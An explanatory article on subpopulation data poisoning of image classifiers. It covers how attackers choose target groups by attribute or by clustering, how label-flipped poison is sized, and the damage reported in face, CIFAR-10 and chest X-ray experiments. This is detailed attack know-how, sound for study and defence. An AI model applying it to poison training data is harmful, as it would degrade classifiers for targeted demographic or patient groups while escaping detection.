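# Selecting target subpopulations for data poisoning attacks on image classifiers

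## What poisoning a subpopulation means and how its effects are measured

In a subpopulation data poisoning attack, an attacker adds a small number of bad examples to a machine learning model's training data so that the model fails on one kind of input and works more or less normally on everything else. In image classification, the attacker might want a vehicle recogniser to misclassify green cars, or a program that guesses gender from photographs to fail on older faces. The targeted images form a subpopulation, or group, which is a subset of the data whose members share an attribute or lie close together in a model's representation (the vector of activations that a layer of the network produces for each image). A few dozen bad images can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on some groups but only slightly reduce it on others, so much of the research is about how an attacker would choose the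 group.

### How training works, and how outsiders can reach it

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. CIFAR-10, a research dataset of 60,000 small photographs, has ten labels, including frog, truck and automobile. The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A network can have from a few thousand parameters to well over a hundred million.

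Training sets the parameters. The developer supplies example images, each with a label, and a loss function that scores how far the network's output is from those labels. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the supplied label, averaged over the examples. It is near zero when the network is confident in that label and large when the network gives it little chance. The training program draws a random batch of images, works out the gradient of the loss (the direction of parameter change that would raise it fastest) and takes a small step the opposite way:

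θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ

Here θ stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss on the batch and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The program repeats this update many times, usually passing over the whole collection more than once. Developers often shorten the work by transfer learning, in which they take a network already trained on a large collection and retrain either only its last layer or all its layers.

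No step of this procedure checks that a label is true. A picture of a frog with the label "truck" moves the parameters towards classifying such pictures as trucks. Because the network at first gives that label a low probability, the loss on the picture is high and it changes the parameters more. Anyone who can get the picture into the collection has some influence on the result.

Attackers can add data to large training sets by many routes. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which was trained on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and Google's word prediction models, which are trained on data from Android phones. A few Reddit accounts or phones would be enough to add data to either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy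 of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that an attacker with little money could control part of the public datasets that developers train on, but it also describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in practice. Its documented cases are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from incoming data after release, and none classified images. The evidence on subpopulation attacks against image classifiers comes from laboratory experiments.

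### Four kinds of poisoning

Jagielski and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by the inputs on which the attacker wants accuracy to fall and those on which it should stay the same. An availability attack aims to lower accuracy on all inputs. A targeted attack aims to lower it on one or a few specific images that the attacker already has. A backdoor attack trains the model to misclassify any input that contains an added pattern, called the trigger, while preserving accuracy on clean inputs. A subpopulation attack aims to lower accuracy on every member of a group, including images that nobody has taken yet.

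| Attack | What the attacker wants misclassified | Extends to unseen images | Attacker must alter test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | As much as possible | Yes | No |
| Subpopulation | Any member of one group | Yes | No |
| Targeted | Particular known images | No | No |
| Backdoor | Any image with the trigger | Yes | Yes |

Targeted, subpopulation and availability attacks differ only in scope. A targeted attack aims at a single image, a subpopulation attack at a group, and an availability attack at all of the data. Backdoor attacks also require a second intervention after training. In the best-known example, BadNets (2017), the attacker places a small pattern on images of traffic signs in the training data and must then put the same pattern on every sign that the model is to misread. NIST's taxonomy describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control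 over both training and test data. Backdoors have also tended to need more poisoned data. The BadNets experiments begin at 10% of the training set, according to *Poisoning attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Severi and Oprea (2021).

A backdoor stays dormant until someone presents the trigger. A subpopulation attack doesn't need that second intervention, but the poisoned group is misclassified all the time, so any developer who tests the model on that group can see the errors.

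Jagielski, Hand and Oprea introduced the idea in 2019 in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, a paper at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Their experiments used no images, only UCI Adult, a table of census records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They were concerned with finance and fairness, and specifically that a lender's or employer's model could go wrong for one demographic group. A longer paper with the same title, which circulated in 2020 and appeared at the security conference ACM CCS in 2021, kept the definitions and extended the experiments to photographs and film reviews. It also added stronger ways of making poison, tests of existing defences and a theorem on the limits of defence.

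NIST's taxonomy does not give subpopulation poisoning its own class. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under targeted poisoning, one of several integrity violations, which are attacks that make a model produce the outputs an attacker wants. This category fits only loosely, because their glossary defines targeted poisoning as changing predictions on a small number of targeted samples. A subpopulation attack has no fixed list of samples and, as they note, generalises to the whole group. They also present label flipping as the method for text and tables and optimisation as the method for images, although all the subpopulation attacks on CIFAR-10 in the longer paper used label flipping. Alina Oprea co-wrote the taxonomy and both attack papers, so the taxonomy is not an independent assessment of the attack.

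### What the attacker has

The longer paper's threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can do, is fairly restrictive. The attacker can add only a small number of poisoned examples to the training set, and cannot change or delete existing examples or alter the images the model classifies after training. The attacker also cannot see the victim model's parameters or its training data. This matches someone who leaves images where a developer's collection program will find them.

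The attacker does have auxiliary data, a separate set of labelled images from the same distribution as the training data, and enough computing power to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim that helps in choosing a group. In most of the experiments the attacker also knows the victim's architecture and loss function, though in one experiment the architecture is unknown. Severi and Oprea call this a gray-box setting, between full knowledge and none. The workshop version assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the learning algorithm. This was easier to arrange there because groups came straight from the columns of the table, so no surrogate was needed.

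Two of these assumptions favour the attacker. The first is that the attacker has as much labelled data as the developer. Jagielski and colleagues split the 50,000 official training images in CIFAR-10 evenly between the two, and gave each 7,000 images from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. The second is that the attacker controls the labels on the poisoned images. An image scraped from the web may come with whatever caption its uploader wrote, but a developer who pays people to label the images afterwards will undo much of an attack that relies on wrong labels. Researchers call poisoning without control over labels "clean-label", and according to NIST's taxonomy most work on targeted poisoning assumes it, because wrong labels make the task too easy.

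### Target damage and collateral damage

To say which images are in the group, the attacker fixes a filter function F, a rule that returns 1 for inputs in the target group and 0 for all others. Write D for the clean training set, D_p for the poisoned examples and A for the learning algorithm, so that A(D) is the clean model and A(D ∪ D_p) is the victim model. Two quantities then describe an attack:

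Target damage = Pr[A(D ∪ D_p)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − Pr[A(D)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1]

Collateral damage = Pr[A(D ∪ D_p)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0] − Pr[A(D)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0]

Target damage is the error rate inside the group after poisoning minus the error rate before, and collateral damage is the same difference outside the group. If the clean model classifies 90% of a group correctly and the poisoned model 40%, the target damage is 0.5. A successful attack causes large target damage and small collateral damage with few poisoned examples. Both measures count any wrong answer, so an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer needs a stricter measure.

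The probabilities refer to fresh data, so researchers estimate them on test images that neither the victim nor the attacker has used. This distinguishes a subpopulation attack from a targeted one. An attack can make a model misclassify thirty known photographs of dogs without affecting its answers on other dogs, so only held-out images of dogs can show whether the attack affects the group as a whole.

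Target damage cannot exceed the clean model's accuracy on the group, so a group that the model already gets half wrong can lose at most 0.5. Measurements of target damage are also coarse for small groups. A CIFAR-10 group of about 120 training images out of 25,000 should have about 48 members among the 10,000 test images, so each one changes the target damage by about two percentage points. Headline figures are usually worst-k averages, taken over the k groups with the greatest target damage. Researchers find those groups by attacking many and ranking the results, so a worst-k average reflects the attack at its most effective and gives little information about its effect on a group picked in advance.

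Collateral damage needs the most care, because it is an average over a far larger set of images. If the group makes up a share p of all images, the loss of overall accuracy is

p × target damage + (1 − p) × collateral damage.

On CIFAR-10 with a small network, Jagielski and colleagues report a mean target damage of 32.7% and a mean collateral damage of 1.4% over the five worst-hit groups, using as many poisoned images as there were clean ones in each group. The groups averaged 121 training images, or about 0.5% of the training set. In a test set of 10,000, these rates amount to about 16 newly misclassified images inside the group and 139 outside it, though some of the 139 may be due to ordinary variation between training runs. "Low collateral damage" here therefore refers to a low rate, since in absolute numbers most of the new errors are outside the target group.

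The group itself contributes only about 0.16 of a percentage point to the fall in overall accuracy, which a developer who watches only that metric would hardly notice. According to NIST's taxonomy, standard performance metrics usually reveal availability attacks, because those attacks degrade performance on everything. A fall of one and a half percentage points is much easier to attribute to chance.

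### Label flipping and the poisoning rate

The simplest way to make the poison is label flipping. The attacker takes images of the group from the auxiliary data and submits them unaltered, all with the same wrong label. The longer paper uses the label that gives the clean model the highest loss on these images, which is roughly the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. Anyone who inspects a poisoned image will see a normal photograph with a labeling mistake of the kind that large datasets already contain.

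How much poison goes in depends on the size of the group. The poisoning rate α is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean training examples in the target group. If the group has m clean images, the attacker adds αm, the training set ends up with m + αm images of that kind, and the share with the wrong label is

αm / (m + αm) = α / (1 + α).

This assumes the clean labels are all correct. The three rates that recur in the experiments work out as follows for a group of 120 images in a training set of 25,000.

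| α | Poisoned images added | Group's images in training | Share with wrong label | Poison relative to the clean training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 180 | 33.3% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 120 | 240 | 50% | 0.48% |
| 2 | 240 | 360 | 66.7% | 0.96% |

As the last two columns show, less than 1% of extra data is enough to give the wrong label a two-to-one majority within the group, which accounts for most of the attack's appeal. A learner that labelled each group by majority vote would keep the right answer at α = 0.5, face a tie at α = 1 and switch to the wrong answer at α = 2. Neural networks do not follow the majority this exactly, but their accuracy on the group can still fall sharply. In an early result from the workshop paper, using the census data, 78 poisoned records against a group of 47 (α of about 1.7, or 62% wrong labels) reduced a small network's accuracy on that group from 100%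 to 7.74%.

The attacker cannot see the training set and so cannot count m to set the rate. In the workshop experiments, Jagielski and colleagues took the group's size from the victim's data, which they say they did only to compare attacks fairly. A real attacker would have to estimate it from the auxiliary data. High rates can also require more suitable images than the attacker has. An auxiliary set as large as the training set holds roughly m members of the group, and α = 2 calls for twice that many. The workshop experiments repeated examples to cover shortages, and a defender could look for such duplicates.

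An attacker can also start from flipped images and then optimise their pixels. On UTKFace at α = 1, this raised mean target damage over ten groups from 8.4% to 15.5% or 38.6%, depending on the method, for a small model with only its last layer retrained. For a large model with all layers retrained, it lowered mean target damage from 23.5% to 18.2%.

### Three steps, and why the second one matters

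Jagielski and colleagues break the attack into three steps. The attacker first proposes candidate groups, either by matching labelled attributes exactly (FeatureMatch) or by clustering a surrogate model's representations (ClusterMatch). The attacker then selects one group and finally generates poison for it. Because the steps are independent, researchers can use label flipping throughout, vary only the groups, and attribute the difference in damage to the choice of group.

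Earlier work on poisoning took the target as given, often an arbitrary one, and looked for the best poison. The argument for selecting the target carefully is that the flipped labels cause the target damage, while the filter function largely determines the collateral damage. A model can learn a wrong answer for one group without changing its other answers only if it can tell that group apart from the rest. Otherwise, it also gets neighbouring inputs wrong.

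Suppose that a model can only separate two classes of points in two dimensions with a straight line. Jagielski and colleagues contrast a group that such a line could cut off without touching other points with a group that no line can misclassify without also misclassifying a large fraction of the rest. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article, tests this idea with linear classifiers on artificial data. The attack adds poisoned points one at a time until the model misclassifies at least half of the group's test members. A group on the edge of its class was easy to attack. One group in the middle took more than 800 poisoned points, because the correctly labeled points around it in effect protected it. It was hard even to construct a model that misclassified this group without misclassifying many other points.

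Photographs have no such visible layout, and a deep network can draw boundaries far more intricate than a line. It may easily separate a group that a linear model cannot, so whether a group is separable depends on the model as well as the data. For the same reason, distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to groups of images. Two pictures of the same kind of car can differ in almost every pixel and still lie close together in a network's representation.

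How freely an attacker can choose a subpopulation depends on their motive. Someone who wants to harm a particular demographic group must target that group, regardless of how vulnerable it is to poisoning. Someone who wants a self-driving car to misread street signs, but doesn't much care which ones, can compare the candidate subpopulations and target the most vulnerable.

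## Choosing groups by labelled attributes

The most direct way to choose a group is to describe it in words, such as "green cars" or "women over 60", and take every image that fits. Jagielski and colleagues call this method FeatureMatch. It suits an attacker who already knows which group to harm.

### Matching on annotations

FeatureMatch needs annotations, which are labels on each image other than the class that the model predicts. An annotation can be finer than the class, like the colour of a car when the class is "automobile", or separate from it, like a person's age when the class is gender. The attacker picks one or more annotations and sorts numerical ones into bands, because an exact match on age in years would leave very few images in each group. Every combination of values is then a candidate group. If c(x) is the combination for image x and c* is the one the attacker wants, the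 filter function is

F(x) = 1 if c(x) = c*, and 0 otherwise.

A group chosen by labelled attributes includes only images whose labels match. If an age band starts at 60, a photograph of a 59-year-old is outside the group, however much it resembles the photographs inside. Choosing a group this way doesn't require a surrogate model.

Photographs rarely come with attribute labels, whereas the census table already has them in its columns. UTKFace is an exception, because each file name gives the person's age, gender and race. AICIP, the laboratory that publishes the dataset, estimated all three with an algorithm called DEX, and a human annotator checked the results. DEX estimates apparent age by running a cropped face through 20 networks, according to *IMDB-WIKI*, ETH Zurich's web page for the celebrity photographs used to train it. An attacker could therefore label faces by machine with little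 effort, although errors would waste poison on people outside the group. If no existing program recognises an attribute, someone has to look through the images for it, and rarer attributes require looking through more images.

Only the auxiliary images need annotations. If the victim's training data has none, the developer cannot easily measure accuracy on the group.

Clustering a network's representations tends to find groups that are easier to poison, but this doesn't help an attacker whose motive already determines which group to target. Attributes are also usable in the physical world, where anyone can recognise or drive a green car without running a network to find its cluster. Other attackers may want to create a disparity between groups. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes poisoning intended to worsen standard measures of fairness between two groups, defined by a single yes-or-no attribute,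 while limiting the loss of overall accuracy.

### Faces grouped by race and age

Jagielski and colleagues' only image experiment with FeatureMatch used UTKFace, with a model that classified faces by gender. They removed images of children under 15, then gave 7,000 images to the developer and 7,000 to the attacker, and kept 6,054 for testing. Combining five race categories with four age bands (15–30, 30–45, 45–60, and 60 or over) gave 20 possible groups. The victim model was VGG-16, already trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. They retrained only its last layer, which has about 8,000 of the network's 134 million parameters. Without poison, the model was 84.6% accurate.

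| Average target damage, in percentage points | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Worst 5 groups | 9.4 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Worst 10 groups | 5.4 | 8.6 | 14.4 |

One group accounts for much of this. The other four of the worst five lost an average of 14 points at α = 2 and less than 2 points at α = 0.5. The worst group's loss stayed at exactly 40 points while the amount of poison quadrupled, probably because very few test images belong to that group. On the same model, the worst five clustered groups lost more, averaging 33.5 points at α = 2.

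Attacking attribute groups can also require many poisoned images. If all 20 combinations occur, they average 350 training images each, and attacking a group of that size at α = 2 takes 700 poisoned images, equal to a tenth of the clean training set. Only the smallest combinations can be attacked by adding less than 1% to the training set.

Label flipping may also have limited the attack. It gives all the poison for a group the same label, but a group defined by race and age contains both men and women. If Jagielski and colleagues did this here, the label was correct for some of the poison, and even a completely successful attack would have caused errors on only one gender.

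Accuracy fell most for people aged 60 or over in the dataset's catch-all race category, from 100% to 60%. (A misprint in the paper garbles the sign before "60", but only the oldest age band fits.) For White people aged 30 to 45, it fell by 15.2 percentage points. Jagielski and colleagues call the catch-all category Latino/Middle Eastern, but AICIP labels it "Others" and gives Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people as examples. *FIDA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in face recognition, also found lower accuracy for this category and suggests that its mixture of identities may be the reason. The result is therefore weak evidence that Latino or Middle Eastern people in particular are easier to target.

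FeatureMatch also worked on the census data, where Jagielski and colleagues matched on education, race and gender. Accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2. That model receives race and gender as inputs, so it can easily learn a separate rule for Black women. The face model receives only pixels, so for poison to hurt one demographic group more than others, some of the network's internal features must vary with race and age, which the model was never asked to predict. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the model learns demographics independently of their correlation with gender. They retrained only the last layer, so those features must have come from the network's earlier training on ImageNet. A developer can't prevent this kind of attack by deleting the race and age annotations from a dataset.

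The experiment doesn't show how cleanly the model separated these groups. The paper does not report collateral damage separately for attribute groups and clustered ones, so the errors may have spread to people of similar age or appearance.

### Green cars in CIFAR-10

In the earlier *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) also chose their target by attribute, making a CIFAR-10 model classify green cars as birds. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. The attacker controlled a participant and could scale up its changes until they replaced the shared model, which gives far more control than adding images to a training set. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the result a semantic backdoor. It works on unaltered photographs, so it is closer to a subpopulation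 attack than to a backdoor with an added trigger.

The researchers found 30 green cars in the dataset, gave the attacker 27 and kept three for testing. They tested the attack on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of those three images. Jagielski and colleagues later wrote that this work did not evaluate the attack on held-out green cars. That is slightly too strong, but three photographs are too few to show whether the attack generalises to green cars as a group.

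Bagdasaryan and colleagues also arranged the data so that only the attacker had images of green cars. This left no correctly labelled ones to counteract the poison, as there would be in ordinary poisoning. A single round of the attack raised the rate of "bird" answers to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task, but the effect faded as other participants kept training. Poisoned data alone had no such effect in one round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who could only poison data had to control 20% of the participants to match what model replacement achieved with 1%.

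The choice of attribute mattered even here. Targeting cars in front of striped walls worked better than targeting green cars, although the attacker had only nine training images of cars in front of such walls. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the other participants' images, so that those participants' training overwrites the attack sooner.

### Patient groups in medical images

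A radiology study covered more groups and used much larger test sets. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect pneumonia using a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. In each experiment, they changed some of one patient group's labels from pneumonia to "no finding" so that the model would learn to miss the disease in those patients. They attacked 17 groups, which were the two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age band.

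This attacker alters existing labels, which requires access to the dataset itself. Kulkarni and colleagues measure the amount of poison by r, the share of the group's pneumonia images whose labels they flipped. Adding images at α = 1 makes half the labels in a group wrong, which corresponds roughly to r = 0.5. At r = 1 the group has no correctly labelled pneumonia images left, a result that adding images cannot produce. Kulkarni and colleagues also flipped labels in the validation set, which developers use to monitor and tune training, so only the test images were clean.

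The main outcome was the false negative rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model classifies as healthy. For each group, Kulkarni and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the gap between its false negative rate and the overall rate as r rose. The slope of that curve is their vulnerability score. A positive score means that the group's false negative rate rises relative to the overall rate as r increases. The table gives the score of each targeted group for three network architectures.

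| Targeted group | Share of training images | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 56% | 3.59 | 4.31 | 5.48 |
| Female | 44% | 3.91 | 3.70 | 3.46 |
| Aged 0–20 | 6% | 3.85 | 3.07 | 3.37 |
| Aged 20–40 | 25% | 3.11 | 1.82 | 2.47 |
| Aged 40–60 | 44% | 0.94 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| Aged 60–80 | 24% | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.65 |

Kulkarni and colleagues left out patients over 80, a group with only 50 test images. In all three networks, the youngest patients were the most vulnerable age group and patients aged 40 to 60 were the least vulnerable. Kulkarni and colleagues also report that female patients are more vulnerable than male patients, but this holds only for DenseNet121, their main architecture, and reverses in the other two.

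The score needs some caution because it compares each group with an average that includes the group. Patients aged 40 to 60 make up 44% of the images, so when the model misses more of them, the overall miss rate rises too and the gap stays small. The same arithmetic explains why an attack on female patients gives them a score of 3.91 and male patients exactly −3.91. The men's negative score doesn't show that the model diagnosed them as well as before. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried two other versions of the score, and under both, smaller groups were much more vulnerable (rank correlations with group size of −0.87 and −0.89). The version they adopted shows no significant relationship with size.

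Their direct comparisons of error rates are easier to interpret. Flipping 75% of the pneumonia labels for patients under 20 significantly raised that group's false negative rate, but did not significantly change overall performance or the group's AUROC, a common summary of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Before the attack, the group's false negative rate was lower than average. It was still 4 points below average with 50% of the labels flipped and was 5 points above it with 75% flipped, though neither gap was statistically significant. An attacker who chose a rate between those two could harm young patients and leave a model that looks equally accurate for every age.

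Some attacks harm a group other than their target. Poisoning the labels of female patients under 20 gave that group a score of −0.18, while male patients under 20, whose labels were untouched, scored 1.99. Poisoning the young male patients harmed both sexes, with scores of 3.16 and 2.45. The network seems to have distinguished young patients from older ones much better than young males from young females, although the female group had only about 433 training images and the estimate is noisy. An attacker can define a group as narrowly as the annotations allow, but which patients are harmed depends on which groups the model can distinguish.

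Kulkarni and colleagues then ran the poisoned models on two larger collections from other sources, CheXpert and MIMIC. The attack on female patients still had an effect, with scores of 3.18 and 3.12, but the attack on patients under 20 did not, which they attribute to the absence of children in both collections.

Kulkarni and colleagues use "undetectable" in their paper's subtitle to mean that group performance falls while overall performance does not. They did not test any detection method. The attack could still be hard to recognise, because unpoisoned models show similar gaps between groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* reports that models trained on three large public datasets consistently missed disease more often in female, Black, Hispanic and younger patients and in those with Medicaid insurance. A hospital that found such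 a gap could not conclude from that alone that someone had tampered with the labels.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) simulated mislabelling in mammograms, with groups defined by the manufacturer of the imaging machine. When the mislabelling affected the larger group, the model correctly identified 89.8% of that group's positive cases if the validation labels were clean, but only 51.8% if they were mislabelled too. A small, carefully checked validation set may prevent much of the harm even when the training labels are bad. The set would have to include the affected group, and the study simulated only ordinary error, with no attacker trying to evade the check.

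The other approach is to remove demographic information from the representation. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) flipped up to 100% of the lung cancer labels for one sex in a set of CT scans, and measured the gap in error rates between the sexes on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap came close to 1 with the original representations, but never exceeded 0.046 with representations processed to hide demographic information. This is strong evidence that the attack depends on the model's ability to distinguish the groups. But a small gap can also mean that the flipped labels have made the model worse for both sexes, so a developer would also need to check accuracy for each sex.

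## Finding groups by clustering learned representations

An attacker with no particular victim in mind can use a model to find groups. ClusterMatch, the other selection method that Jagielski and colleagues introduced, clusters a surrogate model's representations and treats each cluster as a candidate group.

Both methods fit a general definition of a subpopulation as a set of points that are close together under some measure of distance. With labelled attributes, the distance is 0 between two images that share the attributes and 1 otherwise. With clusters, it is the straight-line distance between the network's representations of two images, so an image's group depends on its representation, even if no one can describe what the images in the group have in common.

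### How ClusterMatch works

The attacker first trains the surrogate, usually with the victim model's architecture, on the auxiliary images. The attacker then passes each auxiliary image x through the surrogate and records one layer's activations as a list of numbers h(x). The last layer worked best on CIFAR-10.

These lists can contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, many of which rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens them. It finds the direction in which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Jagielski and colleagues kept ten directions. If h̄ is the average representation and the columns of W are the ten directions, the shortened representation is

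z(x) = Wᵀ(h(x) − h̄),

which is the image's position along each direction. This discards a lot of minor variation, but two kinds of image that differ only in a discarded direction end up in the same place. Jagielski and colleagues give no results for other numbers of dimensions.

The attacker next chooses a number of clusters, k, and runs an algorithm called k-means. It places k centres among the points, assigns each image to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its images. It repeats the last two operations until the assignments stop changing. No round can increase the total squared distance between images and their centres,

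Σᵢ ‖z(xᵢ) − μ_c(i)‖²,

where c(i) is the cluster of image i and μ_c(i) is the centre of that cluster. The algorithm may still settle on different clusters if it starts from different centres.

Finally, the attacker picks one cluster, t, as the target. The filter function is

F(x) = 1 if μ_t is the centre nearest to z(x), and 0 otherwise.

The rule works on any image the surrogate can process, so researchers can also use it to choose which test images to include when measuring target damage. Because k-means ignores class labels, a cluster may contain both cats and frogs. Label flipping then treats the cluster's most common class as the true label and gives all the poison a different label.

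### A worked example

In this invented example, PCA has reduced six auxiliary images, A to F, to two numbers each, and the attacker wants two clusters. The algorithm's centres happen to start on A, at (1, 2), and C, at (3, 3). B is closer to A, while D, E and F are closer to C, so the clusters are {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. The centres move to the averages of these clusters, (1.5, 1.5) and (6.75, 6). C is now 2.12 from the centre of A and B's cluster and 4.80 from the centre of its own, so it joins A and B. The centres move to the new averages, (2, 2) and (8, 7). No image switches after that, so the algorithm stops.

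The attacker can now classify two new images, P and Q, by measuring their distance from each centre.

| Image | Position | Distance to (2, 2) | Distance to (8, 7) | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1.00 | 8.60 | (2, 2) |
| B | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 8.49 | (2, 2) |
| C | (3, 3) | 1.41 | 6.40 | (2, 2) |
| D | (7, 6) | 6.40 | 1.41 | (8, 7) |
| E | (8, 8) | 8.49 | 1.00 | (8, 7) |
| F | (9, 7) | 8.60 | 1.00 | (8, 7) |
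| P (new) | (4, 5) | 3.61 | 4.47 | (2, 2) |
| Q (new) | (5, 5) | 4.24 | 3.61 | (8, 7) |

P and Q are only one unit apart but belong to different clusters. P is more than twice as far from its centre as A, B or C, but it is still a member because the rule assigns every image to its nearest centre. If the attacker poisoned P's cluster, the poison might be too far from P to affect it. Any effect that did reach P could easily reach Q too, and an error on Q would count as collateral damage.

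### Damage on CIFAR-10

Jagielski and colleagues sorted the attacker's 25,000 CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters. They used label flipping to attack a small convolutional network trained from scratch and a VGG-16 with all its layers retrained. Without poison, the small network was 80.3% accurate and VGG-16 was 86.3% accurate.

| Average target damage, in percentage points | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Mean group size |
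|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, worst group | 23.6 | 34.8 | 53.5 | 126.8 |
| Small network, worst 5 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 120.9 |
| Small network, worst 10 | 13.6 | 29.7 | 41.8 | 111.5 |
| VGG-16, worst group | 42.6 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 144.0 |
| VGG-16, worst 5 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 180.9 |
| VGG-16, worst 10 | 20.6 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 175.6 |

The attack was considerably stronger against VGG-16, possibly because larger models learn boundaries more specific to each group. VGG-16 lost 42.6 points on its worst group even at α = 0.5, when a group still has twice as many correct labels as wrong ones. Doubling the poison from α = 1 to α = 2 made almost no difference to VGG-16, but the damage to the small network kept growing.

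At α = 1, the mean collateral damage over VGG-16's five worst-hit groups was 1.3%, close to the small network's 1.4%. A group of 181 training images should have about 72 members in the test set. The attack on VGG-16 therefore caused about 45 new errors inside the group and 129 outside it, reducing overall accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points. On the small network, it caused about 16 new errors inside the group.

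The paper is inconsistent about the size of its most striking attack. According to the introduction, 126 poisoning points induced a classification error of 74% on one CIFAR-10 subpopulation. The results table lists similar target damage for VGG-16's worst group (73.8 percentage points at α = 1 and 74.2 at α = 2) but a mean group size of 144. Both numbers could be correct, because the table averages sizes over the three poisoning rates and a different group may have been the worst at each rate. Jagielski and colleagues don't explain the difference. At α = 1, 126 points would be about 0.5% of the clean training set, and 144 would be about 0.6%.

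### Clusters compared with labelled attributes

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that ClusterMatch is nearly always more effective than FeatureMatch. On images, they compare the two using UTKFace and retrain only the last layer of VGG-16. The table shows the damage to clusters at each poisoning rate and, in parentheses, how much it differs from the damage to groups defined by race and age.

| Average target damage to clusters, in percentage points | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
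|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cluster | 22.2 (−17.8) | 22.2 (−17.8) | 55.6 (+15.6) |
| Worst 5 | 9.4 (0.0) | 13.2 (−0.8) | 33.5 (+14.3) |
| Worst 10 | 7.3 (+1.9) | 12.8 (+4.2) | 29.4 (+15.0) |

Clusters have a clear advantage only at α = 2. At lower rates, the five worst clusters and the five worst attribute groups did about equally badly, and the worst attribute group lost much more than the worst cluster.

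The comparison also favours clusters because there were more of them. The worst five are a twentieth of the 100 clusters but a quarter of the 20 possible attribute groups, so the worst five clusters would look more vulnerable even if the two kinds of group were equally vulnerable on average. Comparing the most vulnerable twentieth of each gives 33.5 points for clusters and 40.0 for attribute groups, although the second figure comes from a single small group and is not very reliable.

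Part of the remaining difference may come from the labels, since some of the poison for the mixed-gender attribute groups may have been correctly labelled. The clusters Jagielski and colleagues show tend to contain mostly one gender, so nearly all their flipped labels would be wrong. This would make clusters easier to attack by label flipping even if the model separated both kinds of group equally well.

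Clusters do take less poison to attack. The five worst clusters averaged 48 training images, so attacking one at α = 2 takes about 96 poisoned images, while an average attribute group would take about 700. The smaller attack also affects fewer people.

The clusters were more vulnerable when all of VGG-16's layers were retrained than when only the last layer was. The five worst-affected clusters lost 24.4 points of accuracy at α = 0.5, 38.5 at α = 1 and 43.2 at α = 2. Mean collateral damage at α = 1 was 2.9%, compared with 0.3% for last-layer retraining. In the most extreme case, 29 poisoned face images raised the error rate on one cluster by 50 points. A cluster of that size should have about 25 test images, so each image changes the error rate by about four points.

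On the census data, the worst five clusters lost 36.7 points at α = 2, while the worst five attribute groups lost 19.5. These results and the face results suggest that clusters tend to be easier to poison than attribute groups, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Why clusters tend to be easier to poison

The training update explains much of this. The last layer of a network computes a score for each class by multiplying the representation by a set of weights, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction. Suppose that the network trains for one step on a poisoned image x_p with the wrong label t. If only the last layer changes, the score for t on any other image x changes by

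Δs_t(x) = η(1 − p_t) h(x_p) · h(x),

where η is the learning rate and p_t is the probability that the network gave to t on the poisoned image. The dot product h(x_p) · h(x) is large when the two representations point in similar directions. Each poisoned image therefore has its greatest effect on images with similar representations, including ones that the attacker has never seen, and less effect on images with very different representations. When earlier layers change too, the representations themselves move and the formula is only a rough guide.

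Correctly labelled images have the same kind of influence in the opposite direction. Suppose an attacker adds 200 poisoned images to target a group of 100 training images. If the group has a region to itself, two-thirds of the labels there are wrong. If it is scattered among 900 similar images from outside the group, only about 17% of the labels in the region are wrong (200 of 1,200). Groups defined by an attribute can easily be scattered like this, because a network that predicts gender doesn't have to place everyone in one age band together. K-means, by contrast, groups images because they are close together.

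In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) extended the interactive article on linear classifiers, in which correctly labelled neighbours protected a group from poisoning. They used k-means to group artificial two-dimensional points into 16 clusters per dataset. Some clusters were much harder to attack than others. In one dataset with two well-separated classes, the poison needed to make the model misclassify half of a cluster ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the training set.

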